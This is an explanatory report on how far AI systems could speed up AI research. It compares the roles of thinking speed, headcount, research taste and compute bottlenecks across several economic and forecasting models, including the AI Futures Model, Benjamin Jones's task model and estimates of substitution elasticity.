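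Thinking speed depends largely on how quickly a model produces tokens. These are pieces of text, each about three quarters of a word, that the model writes one at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so running more copies of a model does not make any one copy think faster. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 62 tokens a second for that model, which Anthropic released in September 2026. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 53 for Claude Opus 5, a cheaper Anthropic model. Sixty-two tokens a second is about 47 words a second, compared with Forethought's estimate of ten for early 2025. People speak at two or three words a second.

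Models can run much faster on special hardware. Codex-Spark, a coding model that OpenAI runs on very large chips from Cerebras, produces more than 1,000 tokens a second, about 15 times the speed of earlier versions according to InfoQ (2026). But some of that speed comes from using a smaller, less capable model. The Decoder's *OpenAI has yet another new coding model* reports that Codex-Spark scored 58 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of software work, while the full-sized GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77 percent. OpenAI plans to put its larger models on the same chips.

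A developer can also pay for speed without giving up quality. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*, in February 2026 Anthropic began selling a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that responds 2.5 times as fast for up to six times the price. At the full markup, the same money would buy six copies at normal speed. With λ at 0.6, six copies are worth a 2.9-fold increase in speed, so they are the slightly better buy. The faster version is the better buy only if λ is below about 0.51. These are customer prices, and an AI company running its own models might face a better trade-off. Still, the 30-by-30 example leaves out the cost of speed. Even if doubling speed is worth more than doubling headcount, it can be a worse use of the chips.

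Tokens per second also overstate how fast a model thinks, because many models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* therefore calculates the time per task by dividing the number of tokens a model writes by its speed. In November 2026 the quickest model took 0.6 minutes per task and the next 1.1 minutes. The four quickest models all ran on low reasoning settings, while the four most intelligent all ran on high settings or above.

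By a crude calculation, an AI generating 62 tokens a second would be about 19 times as fast as a human if it needed only as many words to solve a problem as a person would need to talk it through. Working around the clock would raise that to 56 times, close to the figure for AutomatedCorp. If the AI needed ten times as many words, it would be less than 6 times as fast, even working around the clock. Speech is only a rough stand-in for human thought, so the true figure could be well outside this range.

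Even a very fast model has to wait for the programs it runs. OpenAI estimates how long a coding task takes by adding the time spent generating text, reading the input and running tools to the network delays. If tools take half the time and generating text takes the other half, generating text 15 times as fast makes the whole task only 1.9 times as fast. When delays outside the model began to matter with Codex-Spark, OpenAI cut the overhead of each exchange between the user's computer and its servers by 80 percent.

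### Experiments and training runs

Some steps in AI research take much longer than running a coding tool. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, writes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that experiments have "serial depth". In a training run, for example, some computations have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but shortening any one experiment takes better technology, such as faster chips. Trammell compares this to improving a robot factory. However many engineers join the team, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each change, probably over several rounds.

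Faster thinking shortens the time spent finding changes and interpreting results in each round, but testing takes as long as before. An AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a person can do 50 days' worth of human thinking during a one-day experiment, and more than 12 years' worth during a three-month training run.

While it waits for an experiment to finish, the AI can run others, study old results and plan the next test more carefully. One of Greenblatt and Lifland's readers thought it most natural to picture an AI workforce this way, as more people with longer to think between experiments. He tentatively expected steeply diminishing returns to that extra thinking. If he is right, much of a 50-fold speed advantage would go into refining plans that were already good enough to test.

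Amdahl's law applies here as well. If unavoidable waiting takes up a tenth of a project at human speed, thinking 50 times as fast makes the project 8.5 times as fast, and no speed can make it more than ten times as fast. If waiting takes up half, the project always becomes less than twice as fast. Davidson and Houlden's formula gives a 7-fold gain for a 50-fold increase in speed, the same as Amdahl's law gives if waiting takes up about an eighth of the project. At 1,000 times human speed, the formula gives a 32-fold gain, while Amdahl's law with that much waiting gives a gain of about 8-fold.

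But waiting times may not be fixed. In a variant of their model, Davidson and Houlden consider the time needed to train each new generation of AI. A developer can use some of its software progress to shorten training instead of improving the AI. In a typical accelerating case, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, and shortening the training runs to keep up takes a sixth doubling. The extra doubling hardly changes their results, and the chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year stays just under 60 percent.

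Researchers can shorten many experiments in a similar way, by testing an idea on a smaller model. That doesn't work when they need to know whether the idea still helps in a full-sized one.

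## The case that research judgment matters most

An AI company whose systems write code almost instantly still has to decide which experiments to run on its limited supply of chips. Some forecasters expect this choice to determine how quickly AI improves.

### Returns to better minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, made a general version of the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked whether a mind that uses its intelligence to make itself smarter would keep improving or soon run out of improvements it could find.

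Much of his evidence came from human evolution. A human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and no number of chimpanzees could design a computer. Each gain in intelligence also doesn't seem to have taken exponentially longer to evolve than the last. The step from Homo erectus to Homo sapiens did not take ten times as long as the step from Australopithecus to Homo erectus.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the history of technology is a good guide to self-improving AI, because human brains stayed much the same while the problems got harder. Economists who estimate the difficulty exponent, β, are measuring how much progress slows when researcher quality is roughly constant. Progress might not slow at all if researchers became smarter with each discovery.

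This is a reason to treat quality separately, but evolution is weak evidence about AI research. Humans differ from chimpanzees in culture as well as in individual intelligence, and a large population that passes on its discoveries can achieve far more than any one person. The argument also does not include an estimate of how much faster research would go if researchers chose better experiments.

### From coder to researcher

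In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland (2025) estimated how much faster AI software would improve with AIs at four levels of ability than with human researchers alone.

| Milestone | Ability | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder | Matches the best human coder | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Matches the best human AI researcher | 25 |
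| Superintelligent AI researcher | Above the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Above the best human by a similar margin at every cognitive task | 2,000 |

A company with superhuman coders has 30 of them for every human researcher it had, and each finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's top human coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that this makes coding about 100 times as fast but research as a whole only 5 times as fast, because people still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results.

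A superhuman AI researcher can also choose and interpret experiments, which raises the speed-up to 25. A more able kind of AI researcher raises it to 250. That gain comes from ability alone, since both kinds are 30 times as numerous and 30 times as fast as the humans they replace. *AI 2027* argued, in a passage quoted in *TastyBench*, a test of research taste in AI models, that without better experiment selection research would "hit sharply diminishing returns due to hardware and latency bottlenecks".

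Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimated how long each step would take human researchers if the supply of chips stayed fixed. They guessed that the step from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher would take 19 years, with an 80 percent range of 2.3 to 380 years. Their median forecast for the same step with AI doing the research was about four months.

Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the forecast relies heavily on intuition. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland said that the takeoff forecast had some influence on when the scenario's milestones occur, but that it mainly served to explain the team's reasoning. The scenario's one-year path from automated coding to superintelligence is therefore not separate evidence for these multipliers.

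### Coding, compute and taste

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a more explicit model, the AI Futures Model. Its two research skills are coding ability, which lets a company run experiments faster, and research taste, which gives it better experiments to run. The group considers taste a much more natural unit than the parallel workers into which Davidson and Houlden convert every improvement.

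The calculation begins with coding labour, the combined output of human programmers and AI coders, which takes the place of N. The model raises it to a power of about 0.5, so a hundred times as much coding labour counts as only about ten times as much. This exponent is a version of λ that applies only to coding.

The model then combines coding labour with compute to get experiment throughput, X, which measures how much experimental work a company gets through in a given time:

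X = ((1 − α) · (C^0.65)^ρ + α · (N^0.5)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Compute has diminishing returns, so a tenfold increase in compute counts as an increase of about 4.5 times. The parameter ρ determines how easily coding labour can replace compute. Its median value, −0.155, corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87. Because this elasticity is below one, throughput has a ceiling no matter how much code the AIs write.

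That ceiling, the speed of research with unlimited coding labour, is very uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 2 to 201 times the present rate. If it is 20 times, which is near the middle of the range in proportional terms, doubling throughput takes about 60 times as much coding labour, and quadrupling it about 13,000 times as much.

The last step multiplies throughput by research taste:

growth rate of S = a · q · X · S^(−β)

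Here q stands only for taste, which is one kind of researcher quality. No exponent reduces its effect, so doubling taste doubles what each experiment yields, and with it the rate of progress. The case for taste depends heavily on the choice to leave out an exponent, because coding, the other skill, has steeply diminishing returns in the same equation.

The model covers thinking speed in less detail. Kokotajlo has said he wants to look more closely at bottlenecks in serial speed, because the model assumes that compute for experiments will be the main constraint.

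### From the median researcher to the best

The model sets the median human researcher's taste at 1 and taste at the 99.9th percentile at 3.7, based partly on a small survey. Taste follows a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor. The 99.9th percentile is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so the factor is 3.7^(1/3.1), or about 1.5.

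A researcher two standard deviations above the median gets about 2.3 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. Davidson used the same factor of 1.5 to illustrate how improvements in ability add up.

AI taste is on the same scale, and each tenfold increase in effective compute raises it by a fixed number of standard deviations. With Lifland's median parameters from December 2025, the increase is about 1.35 standard deviations, which multiplies taste by about 1.8. Redwood Research's rough estimate for general ability was 1.2 standard deviations. The AI Futures Project based its figure on how quickly AIs had moved through the human range on a variety of measures, so it also requires extrapolating from other skills to research.

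The company's overall taste is an average across its researchers, and AIs replace only the researchers they outperform. If an AI one standard deviation below the median replaces everyone worse than itself, the average rises by only about 2 percent. An AI at the median raises it by 12 percent, and an AI one standard deviation above the median raises it by 46 percent. At two standard deviations above, the average more than doubles. Once the AI is better than everyone, the company's taste equals the AI's.

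This pattern could make AI judgment look unimportant until shortly before it became very important. A company could use AIs with the taste of an ordinary researcher and see only a modest benefit, even though AIs with taste a few standard deviations better would triple its rate of progress.

### When taste alone is enough

Suppose that AIs do all the research and that coding labour and compute stop growing. Better software still raises effective compute, which improves the AIs' taste, which leads to better software. Let m be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. Taste then grows in proportion to S^m, and the equation becomes:

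growth rate of S = constant · S^(m−β)

This is the closed loop from the simplest growth model, with m in place of λ, so progress accelerates if m is greater than β. The AI Futures Project calls this a "taste-only singularity", because in the equation the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. The full model limits how good taste can get, so this never literally happens.

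Lifland's median parameters from December 2025 put m at about 0.25 and β at about 0.32. Each doubling of software then takes about 5 percent longer than the last. Taste doubles once for about every four doublings of software, so each doubling of research speed takes about 20 percent longer than the last. With taste as the only source of improvement, progress stalls in the median case.

The parameters are uncertain enough that 38 percent of Lifland's simulations do accelerate through taste alone. In 17 percent, the acceleration is at least as steep as with the median parameters of *AI 2027*, where each doubling of research speed took about 70 percent as long as the last. Most of the change since *AI 2027* comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI taste improves.

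AI can still advance quickly without a taste-only singularity, because the full model also includes growing compute and some further gains from coding. In the median simulation, AI takes about five years to go from automating coding to superintelligence, but in about a quarter of simulations it takes less than a year. Lifland's own median was two years, after he considered factors outside the model, such as the possibility that AI could also speed up the design and production of chips.

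### The forecasts in 2026

The first revision made little difference to this part of the model. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo made minor changes that sped up his predictions for the period after coding is automated. The update's main change was that he and Lifland expected fully automated coding about a year and a half sooner.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) revised the model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* after seeing unpublished tests of AI research taste. Lifland raised his estimates of both the rate at which AI taste improves and the gap between median and top researchers. Halstead, whose forecasts were new to the series, chose higher values for both. Kokotajlo kept his estimates of the rate, which were already higher than theirs.

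| | Lifland, earlier | Lifland, August | Halstead, August | Kokotajlo, August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate at which AI taste improves, in the model's units | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.69 | 3 |
| Taste of a top researcher (median = 1) | 3.7 | 4 | 4.35 | 4 |
| Taste doublings per doubling of effective compute, m | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Time for each doubling of research speed | 20% longer | 7% longer | 8% shorter | 11% shorter |

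The August figures in the bottom two rows are recalculations that scale Lifland's December value of m by the changes in the top two rows and leave his β unchanged, so they don't reproduce the three forecasters' full models. They do show that small differences in the estimates of taste can change the result. All three forecasters believe that top researchers have between 4 and 4.35 times the taste of median ones, but only Halstead's and Kokotajlo's values for taste produce acceleration.

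Another change in August slowed takeoff in the model. In earlier versions, a company could benefit from better software without waiting to train a new AI. The revised version simulates the training run, which makes the very fastest takeoffs less likely. Taste may therefore, in principle, improve enough to sustain acceleration, even though each round of improvement takes time to reach the AIs doing the research.

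By November the forecasters had moved much further. Starting from an estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress by the evaluation organisation METR, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had already sped up progress there to 1.7 times its past rate. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive in the group, the August model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

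All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this as an AI so good that a company would rather give up all its human researchers than give up the AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world. Before the November estimate, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50 percent chance of such an AI before 2029.

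Two of their calculations use taste directly. In the first, if AI taste keeps improving at its recent rate without accelerating further, it reaches the level of the best human researchers in July or September 2027, depending on how the calculation handles uncertainty. The second keeps only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median date in those simulations is February 2027, and in a typical one, AIs already have the taste of a median researcher in September 2026.

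The November evidence suggests that highly capable AI researchers are closer than they seemed, but it is weaker evidence on whether taste alone can sustain acceleration. That depends on m and β, and a 1.7-fold speed-up could come from better coding as well as better taste. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the model's error and reached no firm conclusion. The 38 percent estimate is out of date because it predates both the August changes and the November surprise. Lifland's higher values for taste suggest a higher figure.

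Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to a different step, the one from AI research to other fields. Lifland and colleagues estimate a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every cognitive task before 2028. As Tadepalli points out, METR's findings concern only AI research. An AI with excellent taste in machine learning experiments might still lack the data it needs to become an expert in other fields. This weakens the forecast of general superintelligence, but such an AI could still accelerate AI research.

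### Who sets the direction

At a company, a few senior people, rather than the staff as a whole, usually decide which projects get the most compute. One reader of the AI Futures Model objected that these people probably contribute more than their share of the headcount would suggest.

In a company of 1,000 researchers, the model's distribution gives an average taste of about 1.09. If the best researcher, with a taste of 3.7, leaves, the average falls by about a quarter of one percent. That would greatly understate the loss if that researcher had chosen the company's main line of research.

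The modellers accepted the point. They had meant to replace the simple average but ran out of time. A more accurate version would have to track how much compute each human and AI can use for experiments, which they thought would be complicated. They added that the model also leaves out ways human and AI taste could complement each other.

The correction could reduce the expected gain from AI. In the present model, replacing everyone with an AI that matches the best researcher raises taste from 1.09 to 3.7, a 3.4-fold improvement. If good leaders already give the company an overall taste of 2.5, the same AI raises it only about 1.5-fold. Davidson ran into a similar issue when he compared top researchers with a company's actual staff.

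Once AIs outperform everyone, how the model averages taste no longer matters, because copies of the same AI all have the same taste. The objection therefore affects the estimated jump when AI takes over research more than it affects what happens afterwards.

### Beyond the human range

The same reader questioned what happens when the factor of 1.5 is applied repeatedly. Three standard deviations multiply taste by roughly 3.7, so nine multiply it by 3.7^3, or about 50. He had no idea whether an AI nine standard deviations above the median would find research ideas 50 times as good. In a normal distribution, only about one person in nine billion billion would be that far above the median.

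The modellers replied that the exponential is a good approximation around the human range, but that the full model doesn't stay exponential because it includes limits on taste. In the small survey, a standard deviation near the top was worth about as much as one lower down, though the modellers advised taking this with "a huge grain of salt". The reply is reasonable, but the survey can't show where the limits lie, and a low limit could end an acceleration soon after AI passed the best humans.

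The benefit of 50 times the taste also depends on how much ideas differ in value. A researcher might think of several random experiments and always be able to tell which is best. If the value of experiments follows a bell curve, the best of 50 is only about twice as far above average as the best of four. If a few experiments are far more valuable than the rest, considering 50 can help much more. Better taste therefore matters more in fields with rare, very valuable ideas than in fields where most sensible experiments are about equally useful.

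### Taste that goes stale

The equations make taste depend on effective compute, as if better training automatically made an AI better at choosing experiments. Another reader argued that researchers acquire taste largely from experience. They learn what tends to work by running experiments, reading about them, or talking to people who have run them. As the field advances, their problems become less like the ones they learned from, and some of their judgment goes out of date.

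On this view, a company can't improve taste independently of its experiments. *You can't skip exploration*, an essay on how people and organisations learn, describes research as the product of three factors: how many experiments someone runs, how much they learn from each, and how well they choose what to explore. An AI could read every textbook and still have poor taste in a new area until it or someone else had tried things there.

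Experience could also improve AI taste faster than the model predicts. A third reader pointed out that AI coding tools let researchers run more experiments, so they get more feedback and may develop better judgment sooner. That benefit would shrink once compute, rather than coding, limited the number of experiments.

Stale judgment could easily matter for the taste-only condition. With the recalculated August values, a 3 percent loss of taste per doubling of software would be enough to turn Halstead's acceleration into a slowdown, and a 5 percent loss would do the same to Kokotajlo's.

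But the model may already include part of this effect. Human researchers' judgment also goes out of date, which slows progress, and estimates of β based on human research would include that slowdown. A further deduction makes sense only if AIs are slower than people to update their judgment, for instance because they need many more experiments to learn the same lesson. How much an AI learns from each experiment would then matter as much as its initial judgment.

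## The case that other inputs limit what better researchers can add

An AI company with flawless researchers would still need chips for their experiments, just as a drug company with flawless chemists would still have to test its drugs on cells, animals and people. Some economists and AI researchers conclude that it makes little difference whether a company gets more researchers, faster ones or smarter ones, because any of these speeds up the thinking while the rest of the work takes as long as before.

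### Tasks that AI can't speed up

Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) turns this idea into a model. Jones is a different economist from Charles Jones, who proposed the growth equation that forecasters use. The model divides research into necessary tasks. How much AI speeds up progress depends on the share of tasks it can perform, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Bottlenecks are strong when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is low, so that doing one task very well can't make up for doing another slowly.

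Suppose machines, including AI, become infinitely productive at their tasks, which then cost nothing. If those tasks used to take up a share s of the research budget, progress speeds up by a factor of:

gain = (1 / (1 − s))^(1 / (1 − σ))

In the main example, s is a third, roughly the share of American research spending that goes on things other than labour, and σ is 0.5. Infinitely productive machines would then speed up progress by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25. One factor of 1.5 comes from the money the laboratory saves, which lets it spend 1.5 times as much on the remaining tasks. The other comes from Amdahl's law, since the whole takes two thirds of the time when a third of the work becomes instantaneous. Machines that are a hundred times as productive already achieve most of this gain, making progress about twice as fast.

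In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed talking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task, and about what else becomes the limit once intelligence is very high. Benjamin Jones uses the model to address this. In the model, a 1 percent rise in machine productivity speeds up progress by s percent, or a third of a percent in the example. This return falls as machines improve, because better machines take up less of the budget. After a hundredfold improvement, s is only about 5 percent, so another 1 percent rise in productivity speeds up progress by 0.05 percent.

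AI can also take over tasks from people. If it took over 90 percent of them and every machine in the laboratory became infinitely productive, progress would be up to 225 times as fast. If it took over only 25 percent, the limit would be 4 times. The figure of 225 requires perfect microscopes and particle accelerators as well as perfect AI, and Benjamin Jones warns that ordinary equipment would hold the gain down. His formula implies that if AI took over 90 percent of people's tasks but equipment stayed as it is, progress would be at most 6.25 times as fast. Equipment would keep its third of the budget and the tasks left to people another fifteenth, which makes s 0.6.

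Even if AI did everything people now do, perfectly and for free, progress would be only 9 times as fast, because the equipment would still cost money. This limit is the same whether the AI researchers are infinitely numerous, fast or clever.

The value of 0.5 for σ comes from an earlier study of research teams in hundreds of fields, by Benjamin Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor. It is evidence about how different people's work combines, so applying it to people and machines is an extrapolation. Jones supports it with an example from economics, his own field. In a minute, a computer can run a large regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

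He expects the limits to differ by field. AI could speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, because that work is almost all thinking, but it might do much less for drug development or particle physics. AI research is hard to place because it is software work that needs expensive experiments. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If σ is 0.5 here too, perfect and free researchers would again make progress only 2.25 times as fast.

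Cunningham and colleagues list other possible obstacles besides chips: data, the computing power to run AI researchers, and any work that still needs humans. Some improvements also have a low upper limit. For example, if code already uses half of a chip's capacity, no researcher can make the code more than twice as efficient.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, focuses on the work that needs humans. Like the critics of Davidson and Houlden's conversion, he doubts that any number of weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. In his model, running more copies of an AI doesn't help with a task the AI can't do. With σ at 0.61, unlimited AI labour raises research effort at most 6-fold if AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370-fold if it can do 90 percent. In 85 percent of his simulations, the human share of the work shrinks fast enough that it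 doesn't prevent acceleration. But he deliberately leaves out compute for experiments, so the simulations don't test whether chips would be the limit.

### How high the ceiling is

The case about chips needs only two inputs, research labour and compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) combines them in a constant-elasticity function, in which σ stays the same however much labour there is. If the two inputs have equal weights and compute is fixed, unlimited labour speeds up progress by at most:

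ceiling = 2^(σ / (1 − σ))

The exponent is one lower than in Benjamin Jones's formula because the company can't spend what it saves on extra chips. Economists have estimated σ at about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, AI software could never improve more than about 6 times as fast as it does now, even with trillions of superintelligent researchers. The table gives the speed-up for different amounts of labour. The ceilings are Forethought's, and the other figures follow from the same function.

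| Elasticity, σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

The four rows are close together at ten times the labour, so a company that had expanded its research labour tenfold could hardly tell which row applied to it. At 100,000 times the labour, the figure in the top row is nearly 60 times the figure in the bottom row. Forethought similarly objects that the economic estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, yet forecasters extend them across many powers of ten.

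Forethought also thinks the low ceilings are implausible in themselves. With unlimited researchers, a company could test ideas on smaller models, stop failing experiments early and optimise every part of its software, whereas a washing machine factory has few such opportunities. Based partly on conversations with AI researchers, Forethought judges a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, which puts σ between about 0.83 and 1.

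Historically, labour and capital seem to replace each other more easily over long periods than from one year to the next, perhaps because firms invent new ways of working that suit the labour and capital they have. Factories might need decades to do this, but Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AIs could reorganise their own research in days or weeks.

### What four companies' spending reveals

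Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research directly. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from DeepMind (2014 to 2024), OpenAI (from 2016), Anthropic (from 2022) and DeepSeek (from 2023).

The method estimates σ from how the ratio of chips to staff responds to prices. When chips become cheaper relative to staff, a company will buy many more chips per employee if it can easily replace staff with chips, but not if it needs both in fixed proportions. This assumes that companies choose the cheapest way to do a given amount of research.

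The answer depended on the measure of compute. With raw computing power as the measure, σ was 2.58, meaning that each time wages doubled relative to the price of compute, companies used about six times as much compute per employee. Labour and compute would be such good substitutes at that value that there would be no ceiling on what better researchers could add.

The other specification counts experiments close in size to the company's largest models. These models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as chips got cheaper. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't do without these experiments. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are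 useless without extra experiments.

Whether a fully automated research loop can accelerate depends heavily on which estimate of σ is right. If σ is 1 or more, the loop can accelerate under Davidson and Houlden's median values for the other parameters. If σ is below 1, acceleration can last only if the difficulty exponent, β, is negative, meaning progress gets easier as technology advances. But if β were negative, human researchers alone would have been enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

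The data can't show whether raw compute or the number of large experiments is the better measure. Chip prices, wages and model size all changed together over the decade, and 27 observations are too few to separate their effects. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right measure, adding model size to the calculation should not have changed the result, but it changed the result completely. However, the measure based on large experiments relies on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumes, in effect, that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

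That ratio is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs. A change in the ratio over time could bias both results, though an error of the same factor every year would not.

The finding that labour and compute are substitutes is also uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, although a ceiling appears when σ is below 1. In the 2026 paper, they and their co-authors call the findings inconclusive.

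### Two sceptics

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, doubts that AI's contribution to its own improvement is strong enough even to sustain itself, with or without a hard ceiling. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger. He still expects AI to advance very fast by the standards of nearly any other technology, and he notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

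The economics writer Noah Smith published Naam's essay on his blog and summarises its main arguments in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026). Naam argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process. He also argues that each gain in capability speeds up research by less than the last, so keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money. In September he saw no sign of acceleration, though METR's November estimate for Anthropic has since weakened that argument. Smith adds that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas did find faster progress, but at a rising price per unit.

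Naam draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but their rough calculation gives a much smaller gap than Naam's. They measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests. Acceleration sustains itself only if each one-point rise makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that each one-point rise has added about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, so this effect would have to be about 1.7 times as strong. They also think the figure has been rising. Naam is right that the estimate falls short, but a gap of that size could close quickly.

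In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) predicts that AI will become central to building better AI, but that friction, rather than a single missing input, will make progress look more linear than exponential. He argues that the more agents and compute a company applies to a problem, the more of their work is lost or repeated. He also borrows the idea of a "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who thought that each advance in understanding intelligence would make the next one harder.

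Lambert's other argument is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test, but lowering that error doesn't always make the model more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together. He writes that in the later stages of training, over 90 percent of the difficulty is in gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance without making the model worse at something else.

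According to Smith, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes almost the opposite view. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI improved suddenly because it could check its answers and practise thousands of times. Patel and Lambert disagree about how soon AI will be a better researcher. If Patel is right, Lambert's point about narrowness is no longer a strong objection, but the complexity brake still applies. In the growth equation, that brake is a high β, which the other models already include.

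### Where quality belongs in the equation

The ceilings above treat a better researcher as extra labour. The main reply is that a better researcher also gets more from each experiment. Write F for the function that combines labour and compute into research effort. If quality, q, raises only labour, the equation is:

growth rate of S = a · F(q · v · N, C)^λ · S^(−β)

If quality multiplies the whole of research effort, it is:

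growth rate of S = a · q · F(v · N, C)^λ · S^(−β)

Speed, v, and number, N, enter both equations in the same way, and the limit on what they can add is the same in both. The second equation removes that limit only for quality. If σ is 0.71 and, for simplicity, λ is 1, a tenfold improvement in quality makes progress 2.4 times as fast under the first equation and 10 times as fast under the second. The AI Futures Model treats research taste the way the second equation treats quality.

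Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments a month, 5 of which lead to an improvement. Faster programmers can prepare the experiments sooner, but the chips still allow only 100. A researcher who chooses better experiments and finds 10 improvements in 100 would double the company's progress with the same chips.

Choosing better experiments also has limits. If 5 in 100 experiments now find an improvement, better choices can raise the success rate at most 20-fold. Beyond that, better researchers would have to find larger improvements or design experiments that use fewer resources. Researcher quality may therefore multiply research effort only up to a point.

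Better researchers could also learn more from the same compute by running smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu include a factor for how well researchers can predict the behaviour of large models from small ones. If an experiment a thousandth of the full size is informative enough, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. They treat this factor as fixed, so it has no effect on whether research accelerates. If AIs were better than people at such predictions and kept improving, the number of useful experiments would grow even if the number of chips did not.

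Forethought argues that doubling an algorithm's efficiency lets a company run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. This helps less if the experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu observe that better algorithms improve the experiments and the main training run by the same proportion. A company that uses the gain to train a more capable model can still run only as many experiments at that model's size as it could at the previous model's size.

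The value of better researchers depends heavily on whether small experiments are enough to find and validate algorithmic improvements. Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. If that holds for future improvements, better judgment can save only some of the compute.

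Forethought replies that over ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against the most extreme version of the bottleneck, in which progress depends only on those experiments. It is weaker evidence about the companies that made the largest models, because their share of the world's chips could have grown.

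Speed and quality are not fully separate, because researchers who think faster can think more about each experiment and may choose better ones as a result. Some of the benefit of speed would then belong outside the function F, along with quality. How much depends on whether more thinking can replace good judgment. We can't learn this from the estimates based on company spending, because they treat all researchers as identical.

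### Telling the two equations apart

The two equations differ on whether better researchers add less as compute becomes scarcer relative to labour. Suppose a company doubles the quality of its researchers, with σ at 0.71 and λ at 1 again. If quality raises only labour, progress speeds up by 38 percent at the original balance of labour and compute, but by only 9 percent once the company has a hundred times as much labour. If quality multiplies everything, the speed of progress doubles in both cases.

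A company could test this by giving stronger and weaker research teams the same amount of compute, then repeating the comparison with much less. If the stronger teams kept the same proportional lead, that would favour the equation in which quality multiplies everything. If their lead shrank, compute would be limiting the better researchers as well.

Cunningham and colleagues propose a related trial, in which companies randomly vary how much labour and experimental compute each team receives. Because this would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour instead of human labour. Comparing a stronger AI model with a weaker one, at the same speed and with the same number of copies, would separate the effect of quality from the effects of speed and number.

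Their cheapest suggestion is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would help estimate σ, but the survey would also need a question about how much more progress the same number of better researchers would make. Managers could answer that question for teams with plenty of chips and for teams with few.

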